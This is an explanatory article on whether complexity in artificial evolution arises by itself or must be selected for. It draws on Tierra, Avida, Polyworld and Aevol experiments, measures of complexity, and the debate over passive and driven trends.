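# Whether complexity emerges spontaneously in artificial evolution or must be selected for

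## What do complexity, fitness and selection mean in artificial evolution?

Artificial evolution is an evolutionary process run on things people have made, usually programs or simulated creatures inside a computer. Engineers use it to breed designs. Researchers in artificial life, the field that studies lifelike processes in man-made systems, use it to watch evolution from a known starting point, often at a few seconds per generation. Some of their systems reward only survival and copying, while others reward behaviour the designer has chosen. Researchers have long disagreed about whether complex behaviour appears by itself or only when the designer makes selection favour it. Part of the disagreement is about words, because fitness, selection and complexity each have more than one meaning.

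Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three conditions for evolution to occur anywhere: replication, variation and differences in fitness. A digital organism, a program that copies itself, mutates and competes with others inside a computer, can meet all three. Its genome is the list of instructions it executes, which it copies into fresh memory to produce offspring. Variation comes from copying errors. In the experiments that Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) describe in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, each copied instruction had a 0.25% chance of changing into another, and each copied genome had a 5% chance of gaining an instruction and a 5% chance of losing one. At those rates, about one in five offspring of a 50-instruction parent differs from it. Programs reproduce at different rates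 because they compete for limited space. The world in those experiments held 3,600 programs and every birth overwrote an existing one, so a variant that copied itself faster spread at the expense of slower ones.

### Who reproduces, and what fitness means

In the simplest systems, programs compete only for space and processor time. Tierra, which Thomas Ray described in 1991, started with one hand-written program that copied itself into a block of empty memory. Once the copies had filled the block, the system deleted older programs to make room. The programs evolved to copy themselves faster, although nobody had set speed as a goal (Taylor 2014, *Evolution in Virtual Worlds*). Selection of this sort is implicit, meaning that it arises only because some replicators (programs or patterns that bring about copies of themselves) leave more copies than others in limited space or time. *Computational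 Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues 2024) describes experiments that had no hand-written ancestor and began with random programs that overwrote one another.

Avida, which Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created in 1993, keeps the self-copying programs and adds a reward for performing tasks. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* explains that a program that performs a computation from the experimenter's list receives extra processor time and so replicates faster. This reward is an explicit objective, which is a score or reward that the designer defines and that wholly or partly determines which individuals reproduce. It supplements implicit selection, since a program that performs no task can still reproduce, but more slowly than one that earns the reward.

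Engineers mostly work with candidates that do not copy themselves. The researcher writes a fitness function, a formula that gives every candidate a score. For a legged robot, the score might be the distance it walks before it falls. A program outside the population then copies the high scorers with mutations. Lehman and colleagues compare this to a horse breeder who mates the fastest horses. In the 1990s, Karl Sims used this method to evolve the bodies and movements of simulated creatures, scoring them on moving forward or following a target.

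"Fitness" therefore has opposite roles at the two ends of this range. In Tierra it is a tally after the event, the number of copies that a program turns out to leave. In Sims's work it is a score that comes before the copying and determines it. Avida lies between them, and Lenski and colleagues give an exact expression for it:

fitness = (L / E) × M

Here L is the length of the genome, E is the number of instructions the organism executes in one life cycle, and M is the product of its task rewards. The ancestor had L = 50 and E = 189 and performed no task, so M = 1 and its fitness was about 0.26. The simplest task multiplied M by 2 and the hardest by 32. A longer genome takes longer to copy, but including L in the fitness formula roughly cancels that disadvantage, so genome growth in this set-up is weak evidence that long programs do better in general.

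Ray rejected predefined fitness functions because he thought self-reproducing organisms could find ways of exploiting one another that no designer would have thought to reward. Taylor accepts the point only in part. Self-reproduction does not guarantee that new kinds of interaction can evolve, and in Tierra the instruction set Ray designed limited what one program could do to another. Tierra and Avida also forbid programs to write over their neighbours' code. Taylor (2015), in *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems*, calls this a critical decision, because evolution did not last in the earlier game Core War, where programs could overwrite each other freely.

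Some systems don't fall clearly on one side. *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System* (Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and Ofria, 2024) describes a simulation in which cells reproduce themselves without being scored. But cells in larger groups collect more resource, up to a group size of 12, and a lineage that takes over more than half the population is penalized. These rules reward certain outcomes, although they aren't tasks.

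### Four measures of complexity

Gershenson and Lenaerts (2008) wrote in *Evolution of Complexity*, their introduction to a journal issue on the subject, that no definition of complexity seems best regardless of context. Four measures recur in experiments with evolving programs, and they can give completely different results for the same program.

Program length is the easiest measure of complexity to obtain and the least informative. Biologists call the same problem with genome size the C-value paradox. Genome sizes differ greatly between species but bear little relation to how complex the organisms are, partly because much DNA has no function.

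Researchers estimate a string's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it, by running a text compressor on the string and measuring the size of the result. They use an estimate because no algorithm can compute the exact length for every string. Compressed size is correctly low for repetitive code, but it is highest for random noise, which has no patterns to compress. *Computational Life* corrects for this with a variant called high-order entropy, which is about zero for noise.

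Functional complexity is the number of parts that must work together for an organism to perform a function. To measure it, an experimenter replaces one instruction at a time with a null instruction and checks whether the organism can still perform the function. Lenski's team did this to the first program in one of their populations that could compute EQU, a logic function that compares two strings of bits and marks the positions where they agree. The program had 60 instructions, and losing any one of 35 of them destroyed the function. The count is a minimum, because a program with a spare copy of some part can still perform the function after losing either copy. Partial redundancy made one evolved program appear to need only 17 instructions for EQU, when the shortest program the researchers could write by hand took 19.

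The result also depends on how sensitive the check is. Moreno and colleagues first screened for idle code by looking for any change in resource levels over 2,048 time steps on a small grid. They then had each disabled variant compete against the original in a shared world, split evenly between them, and counted an instruction as critical only if the outcome fell outside the range seen when the original competed against itself. In 21 cases, code that looked idle in the first test turned out to matter in competition.

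Physical complexity is a property of a population in its environment, and no single program has it alone. Adami, Ofria and Collier (2000), in *Evolution of Biological Complexity*, start from the observation that mutation keeps rewriting every site in a genome. At a site that does nothing, all the variants survive and the population drifts towards a random mixture. At a site that matters, the programs with a changed instruction leave fewer offspring, and the site stays the same throughout the population. Suppose there are D possible instructions, and a share p(j) of the population carries instruction j at site i. The entropy of the site is

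H(i) = −Σ p(j) log p(j), with logarithms to base D,

which is 0 if every program carries the same instruction there and 1 if all D instructions are equally common. The physical complexity of a genome of L sites is then

C = L − Σ H(i).

In a genome of ten sites, six of them fixed and four fully random, the entropies add up to 6 × 0 + 4 × 1 = 4, so C = 10 − 4 = 6. Sites can also be partly random. If one of the four random sites held only two of the 28 possible instructions (the number in Adami's version of Avida), in equal shares, its entropy would be log 2 to base 28, about 0.21, and C would rise to about 6.8.

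*Physical Complexity of Symbolic Sequences* argues that a good measure of complexity should give both regular and random strings a score of zero, and that the same sequence may be noise in one environment and information in another. Adami and colleagues give the example of a bacterium that causes a pneumonia-like illness. Its genome has a complexity of nearly a million base pairs in the human nose and close to zero almost everywhere else, where it cannot survive.

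The formula has known errors. It treats sites as independent, although the effect of one instruction often depends on others. For one evolutionary step in Avida, Adami's team estimated a gain of 6.4 ignoring this dependence and 5.7 allowing for it. The formula also gives too high a value just after a successful mutant has taken over, because the useless code it carried has not had time to vary.

The ancestor in Lenski's experiments is a convenient test case for all four measures because 15 of its 50 instructions did the copying and the other 35 were identical do-nothing instructions. The table compares it with an idealised descendant of the same length, in which mutation has harmlessly scrambled the 35 useless sites.

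| Measure | Ancestor as written | After the useless code has scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| Program length | 50 | 50 |
| Compressed size | small: one instruction repeated 35 times takes little space | much larger |
| Functional complexity | 15 | 15 |
| Physical complexity | 50, because a population of identical copies has no variation yet | about 15 |

Each random choice among the 26 instructions in that version of Avida carries about 4.7 bits, so the scrambled stretch adds some 165 bits that no compressor can remove, although the program can do nothing new. Physical complexity instead fails at the start of a run. Only the one-at-a-time test gives 15 in both columns, and it requires someone to name the function in question or measure fitness.

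Adami's team also argued that selection forces physical complexity to increase, because a mutation that loses information about the environment lowers fitness and disappears, while one that gains information spreads. They limit this claim to large, asexual populations that have stabilized between innovations, with a fixed environment and genome length. They also say that simple environments produce only simple genomes. Their own environment rewarded programs for performing computations, so it contained something for genomes to gain information about.

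### Open-ended evolution

A working definition of open-ended evolution is evolution that keeps producing new kinds of adaptation and does not settle into a final state. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) finds that there is still no full consensus on a definition. According to *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (2024), competing definitions mostly require the unending creation of either novelty or complexity. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (Packard, Bedau and colleagues, 2019) reports that a workshop in York listed ongoing adaptive novelty and ongoing growth of complexity separately, and concluded that no single test covers both.

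Novelty and complexity need to be distinguished because a system can have one without much of the other. Packard and colleagues describe a very simple model that produces new entities forever, but they are all statistically similar. Moreno's team followed one population through ten distinct body forms and found that novelty, complexity and adaptation were only loosely linked and sometimes diverged, though they had picked that population out of 40 for its odd shape. *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* suggests, however, that a system stuck at low complexity soon runs out of new forms, and that beyond some level of complexity the supply may be so large that further growth no longer matters.

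Taylor judged in 2015 that variation, inheritance and differential reproduction are not enough for open-ended evolution. Most artificial systems had soon stopped producing anything qualitatively new. He thought open-ended evolution also required organisms that reproduce robustly, a medium that allows a practically unlimited variety of them, parents that can produce offspring more complex than themselves, mutational paths from one viable form to the next, and a continuing drive to change.

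### What the question can mean

In its strongest form, the claim that complexity "emerges spontaneously" means that complexity rises with no selection at all. A self-copying program cannot be shorter than some minimum length, so a population that starts near the minimum and changes at random will spread toward greater lengths, a passive trend. Stephen Jay Gould explained the apparent progress of life on Earth in this way. To test this explanation, an experimenter would choose parents at random and compare the outcome with that of an otherwise identical population under selection. LaBar and Adami (2016), in *Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small and Large Populations*, partly did this by varying population size from 10 to 10,000, since chance outweighs weak selection in small populations. They kept the task rewards throughout, so they weakened selection without removing it.

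A more modest claim is that complexity rises under selection for something else, such as fast copying. Researchers test this by letting programs compete for space without rewarding any task, then counting how many instructions the evolved programs need. Adami's team expected genomes to shrink in an environment that rewards only replication, as they did in Sol Spiegelman's 1960s experiments with replicating RNA.

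Organisms may also create demands on each other. Parasites select for changes in their hosts, which in turn select for changes in the parasites. Taylor counts such arms races among the drives that push towards complexity, whereas other drives bring change without it. Comparing hosts that evolve alone, hosts that face a parasite which cannot evolve, and hosts whose parasites evolve with them can show what coevolution contributes. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* uses a version of Avida suited to this comparison, in which parasites enter a host by performing the same logic function that the host uses to take up resources, though the designers still chose the functions.

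"Must be selected for" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the complex trait itself must bring a reproductive advantage, that its simpler precursors must, or that complexity as such must. An experimenter can test the first claim by rewarding every simpler task but not the complex one, and the second by rewarding only the complex one. Lenski's team ran the second test. EQU, the complex task, evolved in 23 of 50 populations when all nine tasks were rewarded and in none of 50 when only EQU was, so in this system rewarding the final trait alone was not enough. It is harder to tell from their design whether complexity as such needs a reward, because the reward roughly doubled with each extra logic operation a task required. Taylor objects that this engineered the drive towards complexity into the environment. Rewarding every task equally would show how much the increasing rewards contributed.

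The claim that complexity emerges spontaneously can be compatible with the claim that it must be selected for. If evolving parasites make simple defences useful, and complex defences are later built from those simple ones, complexity has emerged without anyone designing a reward for it, even though every step towards it was selected for.

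## Can complexity rise when selection does not favour it?

The first living things must have been close to the simplest that could survive and reproduce, so undirected change would eventually have produced some complex organisms. The biologist John Maynard Smith called this the "obvious and uninteresting explanation" for the growth of complexity. Gould defended it for decades. *How evolution guides complexity* (Yaeger, 2009) summarises Gould's position as the claim that chance alone can account for the increase seen over geological time. *Evolution and Complexity* (Miconi, 2008) also concludes that the increase is most reasonably seen as a passive trend.

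### A random walk with a floor

Suppose that the complexity of a lineage goes up or down by one unit at each step, with equal chances, and that a lineage at the floor can only go up. Without the floor, the position after n steps would have an average of zero and a standard deviation of √n. The floor folds the lower half of that distribution onto the upper half. For large n, the average distance from the floor is then

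mean distance ≈ √(2n/π) ≈ 0.8 √n

This gives 8 units after 100 steps and 80 after 10,000. The rise slows over time, since doubling the average takes four times as long. The simplest forms stay where they were. After 10,000 steps, about 9% of lineages are still within ten units of the floor, while roughly one in a thousand is more than 330 units above it. Looking only at the most complex survivors would show a large increase in complexity, even though every lineage above the floor was always as likely to lose complexity as to gain it.

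A slight upward bias is hard to detect at first. If each step has a 51% chance of going up, the average after 100 steps is about 9 units, compared with 8 without the bias. After 10,000 steps the average is about 225, and only about 0.2% of lineages are still within ten units of the floor.

### How to tell a passive trend from a driven one

The palaeobiologist Daniel McShea proposed several tests for distinguishing driven trends from passive ones in the fossil record. He defined both by their pattern and left the cause open. In a driven trend, most lineages tend to change in the same direction, whereas in a passive trend, only lineages near the minimum complexity are limited in which direction they can change. Selection can produce a driven trend, but so can mutations that add parts more often than they remove them, so finding a driven trend does not by itself show that selection caused it.

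The simplest test is whether minimum complexity rises over time. If a general tendency acts on all lineages, the simplest ones should also become more complex, as they do in the biased walk. Bacteria are still everywhere, which seems to favour the passive account. Yaeger doubts this inference because single-celled organisms mostly do not compete with large animals and often live inside them, so selection could favour complexity among animals without eliminating bacteria. He also criticizes the simulations behind the test, because McShea's model often replaced an ancestor with its changed descendant and gave simple and complex lineages the same risk of extinction. Yaeger expects that the minimum would rise much less under more realistic assumptions, even with a real bias towards complexity.

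Another test examines how complexity varies within a group of related species well above the floor. If the floor alone causes the long tail of complex species, this group should have no such tail, but if a bias acts on every lineage, it should have one too.

The most direct test compares ancestors with their descendants and counts increases and decreases in complexity. *Evolutionary Trends*, an introduction to the subject, warns that the ancestor must be of middling complexity, because the descendants of a very simple one will probably be more complex whichever account is right. The test also needs many pairs. The standard error of a proportion near one half is about 0.5/√N for N pairs, so distinguishing 51% from 50% by two standard errors takes about 10,000 pairs. Palaeontologists can rarely identify even one true ancestor and its descendant, whereas a computer can record every parent in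 a digital population.

Passive and driven trends can occur together. If selection drives some lineages towards greater complexity and others towards less, the result across all of them may be a passive spread. *Quantifying Passive and Driven Large-Scale Evolutionary Trends* (Wang, 2001) therefore divides an observed trend into a driven portion and a passive portion.

### Do parts become different by themselves?

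Gould's account needs a floor on complexity, but McShea and Brandon (2010), in *The Zero-Force Evolutionary Law*, claim that diversity and complexity tend to increase wherever there is variation and heredity, even without a floor or selection. They argue that selection or physical constraints may add to this tendency or overcome it, but never abolish it. Their example is a new picket fence. Pollen stains one picket, an animal chips the paint off another and a third goes mouldy. The pickets become less alike, although nothing favours differences between them.

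McShea and Brandon use "complexity" to mean only the number of types of part, or how much the parts differ. They call this "pure complexity", and it includes parts that are useless or harmful. They anticipate the objection that biologists care about what parts do, and reply that one can't investigate whether selection favours complex structures if the definition of complexity already includes usefulness. That is a good reason for the definition, but it also means that pure complexity can rise without any rise in functional complexity.

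The difference is clear in fruit flies. In *Drosophila mutants suggest a strong drive toward complexity in evolution*, Fleming and McShea reviewed published descriptions of 1,955 laboratory mutants, which live sheltered from predators and hunger, and found 916 that they could score. Among large parts such as legs and wings, the mutants had gained 144 types of part and lost 24. Among smaller parts such as bristles and leg segments, they had gained 119 and lost 55. But most of the gains were failures of symmetry or repetition. A fly with "irregularly shortened" legs, for example, counted as having gained three types of leg. Fleming and McShea suggest that such failures could be raw material for later adaptation, as when one claw of the fiddler crab became a specialized weapon.

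They acknowledge that mutants which lost important parts may have died as embryos and never entered the catalogue, but they assume without direct evidence that this did not bias the count. Another result is somewhat circular. The excess of gains in part types was significant only for mutations they classed as weakly constrained, meaning that the effects vary from one instance to the next, and their scoring method counts irregular effects as new types of part.

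Philosophers have questioned the law itself. In *Puzzles for ZFEL, McShea and Brandon's zero force evolutionary law*, Barrett, Clatterbuck and colleagues (2012) consider a finite population in which half the individuals carry one version of a gene and half carry another, with no selection and no mutation. Chance will eventually eliminate one version, so variation falls from its maximum to zero. McShea and Brandon reply that the lack of mutation is a constraint, and that the law applies only where there are no constraints. But they also count mutation as a force, and the law in its strict form applies only where there are no forces. Barrett and colleagues point out that no population could then meet both conditions. Allowing a little mutation does not help, because the expected variation in the half-and-half population would still fall.

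Their other objection is that whether populations diverge depends on where they start. If selection pushes two populations towards randomly chosen heights, they will probably diverge if they began alike, and converge if one began very tall and the other very short. The picket fence example is persuasive largely because the pickets began identical. Their variance started at its own floor, zero, so the differences between them could only grow.

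Matthen, in *Biology's First Law*, a review of McShea and Brandon's book, adds that nobody knows how strong the tendency is, and that it might be very weak unless something amplifies it. He is unconvinced by their suggestion that organisms could accumulate a great variety of parts and that selection could then remove the useless ones, leaving a working organ. He sees no reason to think mutation supplies enough variety for that. McShea's web page *Complexity* mentions a 2020 book that gives a quantitative version of the law and discusses some of the objections.

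### Turning selection off in Polyworld

A simulation can help test what happens without selection, through an experiment that no biologist could carry out on a natural ecosystem. *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity* (Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns, 2008) used Polyworld, a simulated world whose agents move, eat, fight and mate. An artificial neural network controls each agent, and the agent's genome determines how many groups of neurons the network has, how they connect and how fast the connections learn. Agents use energy by acting and regain it by eating food or one another. No score decides which agents reproduce, so selection is implicit.

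The researchers measured the complexity of the activity in each agent's network over its lifetime, leaving out the input neurons. They used an approximation that can be written as

C(X) = H(X) − Σ H(xᵢ | X − xᵢ)

Here H(X) is the entropy of the whole network's activity, and each term in the sum is the uncertainty that remains about one neuron when the activity of all the others is known. Three small cases show how it behaves, counting entropy in bits:

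- If three neurons fire at random and independently, H(X) is 3 and each neuron keeps 1 bit of uncertainty, so C = 3 − 3 = 0.
- If all three always do the same thing at random moments, H(X) is 1 and no uncertainty remains about any one of them, so C = 1.
- If two fire at random and the third fires only when exactly one of them does, H(X) is 2 and any neuron can be worked out from the other two, so C = 2.

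The measure is therefore low for both noise and uniformity, and high when neurons do different things but still depend on one another.

Each experiment had two runs. In the first, agents lived and reproduced according to their behaviour, and the computer recorded the time of every birth and death. The second run began from the same conditions and repeated those times exactly, but the computer picked two parents at random for each birth and one agent at random for each death. Agents in the second run still moved and saw, so the researchers could measure their neural activity, but their behaviour did not affect their survival or number of offspring. Population size was identical in the two runs at every moment, and the amount of mutation and recombination was statistically comparable.

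Yaeger and colleagues ran ten such pairs, each lasting 30,000 time steps, or about 400 generations. The first agents had nearly the smallest possible networks and would have gradually died out if they had not evolved.

For roughly the first 4,000 steps, complexity rose significantly faster with selection than without it. The agents needed better behaviour to survive, and more complex networks evidently helped. Complexity then levelled off in the selected populations. The unselected populations kept drifting upwards, overtook them by about step 7,000 and stayed significantly ahead from about step 8,000 to the end. Yaeger and colleagues report that complexity reached 0.275 with selection and 0.33 without.

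They explain that complexity levelled off because the agents had evolved a way of life that was good enough. Most further changes to the network would have made an agent worse at living that way, so selection removed them, including many that would have raised complexity. Complexity stayed near this level in seven of the ten selected populations. In the other three, it rose again after step 20,000 to about the level of the unselected runs, apparently because an improved behaviour had appeared and spread.

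The unselected runs also levelled off, but for a different reason. Random mutation had brought the bits of the genome close to an even mix of ones and zeros, which in Polyworld produces a complexity of about 0.33, far below the maximum. In preliminary trials that used complexity itself as the fitness function, the average reached about 0.9, but the agents spent their time spinning in a stereotyped way that would have been of little use under natural selection.

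Neural complexity rose further without selection than with it. Selection mattered most at the beginning, when the agents needed to become viable. Yaeger and colleagues conclude that evolution at the scale of a single species is "entirely driven", but they count selection for stability as driven too, and that produces a plateau rather than a rising trend, whether driven or passive.

The statistical results warrant some caution because the critical value of 1.833, the 5% threshold for a difference in one direction, was applied to differences in both directions. This doubles the rate of false alarms at each point in time to about 10%. A difference that lasts for more than 20,000 steps is less likely to be due to chance, although successive points within a run are not independent.

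Neural activity also used energy in these runs, which might have limited neural complexity in the selected populations. In experiments reported in 2009, Yaeger changed the simulation so that neurons and synapses used no energy, and again found that selection guided complexity, though not always in the same direction. He also found that complexity went together with better-adapted behaviour only when it came from natural selection, not from random change or direct optimization.

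### Does selection force complexity upwards?

The plateau in Polyworld seems to conflict with the argument of Adami and colleagues that selection in a fixed environment can only increase complexity. They mean physical complexity, which is the length of the genome minus the disorder at its sites across the population. They assume a settled population, in which every site that can vary harmlessly already varies as much as it can. Selection removes mutations that spoil useful sites. If a mutation makes idle sites useful, its carriers take over, and selection then keeps those sites the same throughout the population. This reduces disorder and, because genome length is fixed, raises complexity by the same amount. Adami and colleagues compare selection to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary gatekeeper that creates order by letting only certain molecules through a door.

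They followed this process in Avida with genomes of exactly 100 instructions and a 1% chance of error for each instruction copied. Most of the ancestor's code was nonsense, which left plenty of room for new information. The estimated complexity rose over the run, apart from the temporary overestimate after each major innovation. In one transition, between generations 2,991 and 3,194, it increased from 49.4 to 55.0 as the population began to conserve a new stretch of useful code about six instructions long. The estimate depends on which mutants are counted. Counting only neutral mutants, and not those that improved fitness, reduced the gain to 3.0.

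The argument also seems to have a gap. Adami's team assume that a successful mutation always adds information, but some mutations succeed by making the program more efficient. If a mutation allows ten instructions to do the work of fifteen, the program may replicate faster and take over the population, but five sites are now free to vary, so physical complexity falls.

Even where the argument holds, physical complexity cannot exceed the length of the genome, which was 100 in these runs. The environment usually limits it further, because once genomes contain all the information that helps a program reproduce there, mutations cannot add any more. Avida raised this environmental limit by rewarding programs for performing computations. If the environment changes, useful genes may stop being useful and decay, and complexity can drop.

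Yaeger and colleagues suspect that physical complexity actually measures how consistent a species' genomes are. It is highest when an experimenter fills a world with identical copies, as they did at the start of each run. When they calculated it for Polyworld, the selected populations scored much higher, even though the unselected populations had more complex neural activity. Random change had made neural activity more complex while erasing whatever information the genomes held about how to live in that world. Consistency may also have been rising slowly in the selected populations after about step 12,000, as Adami's argument would predict, but the researchers did not test whether the rise was significant.

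Experiments by Joshi, Tononi and Koch (2013) also support the idea that the demands of the environment set the level of complexity. In *The Minimal Complexity of Adapting Agents Increases with Fitness*, they evolved the brains of simple agents that had to cross a maze quickly. At higher levels of fitness, the least complex brain found was more complex. Good performance therefore required some complexity, but more complexity did not necessarily improve performance.

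Auerbach and Bongard (2014), in *Environmental Influence on the Evolution of Morphological Complexity in Machines*, selected virtual creatures for locomotion and found that their body shapes became more complex than chance would explain, which indicates a driven trend. When they penalized complexity, the creatures evolved more complex bodies in complex environments than in a simple one.

### Growth beyond what the task requires

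Complexity can also rise well above what the environment requires. Liard, Parsons and colleagues (2020), in *The complexity ratchet*, tested this in Aevol, a simulation in which genes encode proteins and each protein adds a triangle to the organism's curve. An organism's fitness depends on how closely its curve matches a target. The team made the target a single triangle, which one well-adjusted gene could match. They ran 300 populations of 1,024 organisms for 270,000 generations, at three mutation rates.

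Most of the populations nevertheless evolved complex organisms, which combined proteins of different shapes to approximate the triangle. These organisms were much less fit than the simple ones, and they were neither more robust to mutation nor better at evolving. They almost never became simple again but kept adding complexity, and their fitness rose slowly without exceeding that of the simple organisms.

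Liard and colleagues call this a ratchet. Early on, a mutation towards the one-gene solution raises fitness, but once several proteins have adjusted to one another, the same mutation disrupts their combined effect and lowers fitness. Selection at each step therefore keeps the population from reaching the better solution. When the researchers removed selection, all the organisms quickly lost complexity.

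That last result counts against McShea and Brandon's law as an explanation of what happened in Aevol, particularly since Liard's team measured protein complexity in a way close to pure complexity. McShea and Brandon could answer that the tendency was present but something stronger opposed it. The law is difficult to test because it allows that answer whenever complexity declines.

Removing selection raised complexity in Polyworld and lowered it in Aevol, probably because the two systems decode genomes differently. In Polyworld almost any string of bits describes a brain, and a random string describes a larger one than the first agents had. In Aevol a gene works only if it has the right start and stop signals, and random mutations destroy these more easily than they create them. Without selection, a population drifts towards whatever a typical random genome produces, which may be more or less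 complex than the starting point.

Another kind of surplus growth, called bloat, occurs in genetic programming, where engineers breed programs by scoring them on a task and swapping pieces of code between the high scorers. The programs often keep getting longer even after their scores have stopped improving. For example, if the task is to compute x × x, the program x × x + 0 × (…) gives the right answer whatever numerical expression is in the brackets, so the bracketed code can grow without affecting the score.

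Programs grow partly because there are far more long programs than short ones that do the same thing. Once improvements are rare, a search among equally good programs will mostly find long ones. Useless code can also protect a program from damage when code is swapped. If 10 of a program's 20 elements are useless, a swap at a random point has a 50% chance of landing among them and doing no damage. If 90 of 100 are useless, the chance is 90%. The longer program has more offspring that work as well as it does, so selection can favour padding that contributes nothing to the task. Engineers usually respond by limiting program length or subtracting a penalty for it from the score.

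Bloat makes programs longer without changing their functional complexity. It does not raise physical complexity either, because useless extra sites add as much disorder as length, as Adami and colleagues note. They still consider such growth essential to further evolution, because the extra sites are "blank tape" on which later mutations can record something useful.

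## What evolves when no task is rewarded?

Thomas Ray built Tierra to see what implicit selection could produce without task rewards. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), he hoped for a parallel to the Cambrian explosion, the geologically sudden appearance of many new kinds of animal. Tierra's programs evolved a surprising variety of ways to reproduce, but they mostly became shorter.

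### How Tierra works

Tierra is a simulated computer with one shared block of memory, which Ray called the soup. It usually held about 60,000 instructions. Every program in the soup has its own simulated processor. Ordinary machine code almost always breaks when an instruction changes at random, so Ray designed a language that breaks less often. It has only 32 instructions, and none of them contains a number. To jump to another piece of code, a program gives a short pattern made from two kinds of do-nothing instruction, 0 and 1, instead of a numbered address. The system then looks for the nearest complementary pattern. After "jump 0001", for example, execution continues just after the nearest 1110.

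A program can write only in its own block of memory and in a second block it obtains for its offspring, but it can read and execute code anywhere, including its neighbours' code.

The operating system's slicer gives each program a turn on the processor, and its reaper starts removing programs when the memory is about 80% full. The reaper takes them from the top of a queue that new programs join at the bottom, so a program's risk of removal generally rises with age. A program that executes an instruction wrongly can move up a place, and one that succeeds at either of two difficult instructions can move down. This adjustment is the closest Tierra comes to an explicit objective, since Ray decided that errors should shorten a program's life, but it rewards no task beyond running properly.

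The system creates mutations by flipping about one random bit in the soup for every 10,000 instructions executed, and one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Mutations also arise because instructions occasionally go slightly wrong, for instance by adding two instead of one.

Ray started each run with a single program of 80 instructions, which he had written to debug the simulator. The program finds the markers at its beginning and end, subtracts one address from the other to get its length, obtains a block of memory of that length, copies itself there one instruction at a time and then gives the copy its own processor. The markers take up 48 of the 80 instructions. Making the first copy takes 839 executed instructions. After about 400,000 executed instructions, about 375 of these programs fill the soup and the reaper starts killing programs.

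### Parasites and their successors

The first parasites usually appeared within a few million executed instructions. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray shows how a single changed bit could produce one. The ancestor marks the start of its copying routine with the pattern 1100 and its own end with 1110. If a mutation turns the first pattern into the second, the program wrongly identifies the start of the copying routine as its own end, calculates its length as 45 instructions and produces offspring of that length, without the copying routine.

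Such an offspring cannot reproduce alone, but when it calls the missing routine, the system finds the matching pattern in a nearby program, and the parasite's processor runs that program's copying code. The host loses nothing directly, but it now has a competitor with little more than half as much code to copy. Parasites spread until hosts become scarce. Most parasites are then too far from a copying routine, so their calls fail, and the errors move them up the reaper's queue. The hosts recover, and the two populations rise and fall in cycles.

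Some 79-instruction hosts evolved resistance to parasites. When Ray put a 45-instruction parasite between two of them, it reproduced for a while and then died out, whereas the same parasite coexisted indefinitely with the ancestor. A 51-instruction parasite later overcame the resistance, but none of the 14 other variants of that length that Ray tested could invade.

Programs that Ray called hyper-parasites evolved next. One had 80 instructions and differed from the ancestor in 19 of them. When a parasite used a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine kept control and loaded the parasite's processor with the hyper-parasite's location and length, so the processor copied the hyper-parasite from then on. This drove the parasites to extinction and left a population of closely related programs. Social programs of 61 instructions then took over. They could reproduce only beside similar programs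 because each relied on a marker at the end of its neighbour. Finally, cheaters as short as 27 instructions invaded by settling between two social programs and capturing control as it passed from one to the other. The whole sequence took about a billion executed instructions.

Nobody had rewarded parasitism or resistance to it. Ray concluded that the programs "invent their own fitness functions", because each new form changed what helped the others reproduce. He expected this to make diversity and complexity grow in a self-reinforcing way. The evidence for diversity is fairly good. In one experiment without mutation, Ray started with hosts of 20 lengths, and after 30 million instructions only eight lengths remained. When he added a parasite to the same mixture, 16 lengths survived, including the parasite's own.

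As the relations between programs became more complicated, many of the programs themselves became simpler. The parasites reproduced without the most important part of their code, and Ray thought that social behaviour evolved because it allowed programs to become shorter. The social programs had cut their markers from four instructions to three, which left only eight possible patterns, but they could manage with so few by using a neighbour's markers.

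### Why fast copying shortens programs

Ray studied these communities under conditions that favoured short programs, but he could change this with one setting, the slicer power p. The length of a program's turn is proportional to Lᵖ, where L is the length of its genome. Suppose that it executes k instructions for every instruction it copies. It then needs kL executed instructions to reproduce, and the number of turns this takes is proportional to

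kL / Lᵖ = k × L^(1 − p)

If p = 0, every program gets an equal turn, and a program of 40 instructions reproduces twice as fast as one of 80 with the same k. If p = 1, as is roughly the case in Avida, length cancels out and only k affects how fast a program reproduces. If p = 2, the 80-instruction program reproduces twice as fast as the 40-instruction one.

When selection favoured short programs, they shrank from the ancestor's length to 22, 27 or 30 instructions in different runs, then stopped shrinking. The 22-instruction program could reproduce in 146 steps, 5.75 times as fast as the ancestor. Its shorter length accounts for a factor of about 3.6, and faster copying of each instruction accounts for the remaining 1.6. Adami's team expected this outcome in any environment that rewards only replication.

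Copying in fewer steps sometimes required more intricate code. Each time through its loop, the ancestor copies one instruction, checks whether it has finished and jumps back to the start. A program saves steps by copying two or three instructions before it checks, which programmers call unrolling the loop. Ray (1995), in *Complex Structures*, found this technique in four of eight runs with a different instruction set and an ancestor of 82 instructions. The table gives the results, including the fastest of the three runs that ended at 23 instructions. The last column is the program's length multiplied by the number of steps needed to copy each instruction.

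| Program | Length | Instructions copied per loop | Steps per instruction copied | Steps per reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 82 | 1 | 8.39 | 688 |
| Run 6 | 43 | 3 | 3.33 | 143 |
| Run 4 | 35 | 3 | 3.49 | 122 |
| Run 3 | 26 | 2 | 3.73 | 97 |
| Run 5 | 24 | 2 | 3.96 | 95 |
| Run 2 | 23 | 1 | 4.96 | 114 |
| Run 0 | 26 | 1 | 5.19 | 135 |

Ray doubted that the longer programs were stuck at a poor solution, because they used fewer steps to copy each instruction. But when programs get equal turns, how fast each one reproduces depends on the total in the last column. By that measure the 43-instruction program is the slowest of the evolved ones, so it probably was stuck. The comparison between runs 5 and 2 is better evidence for his point. One extra instruction and a doubled loop saved 19 steps, so selection for speed could favour a more intricate program over a shorter one.

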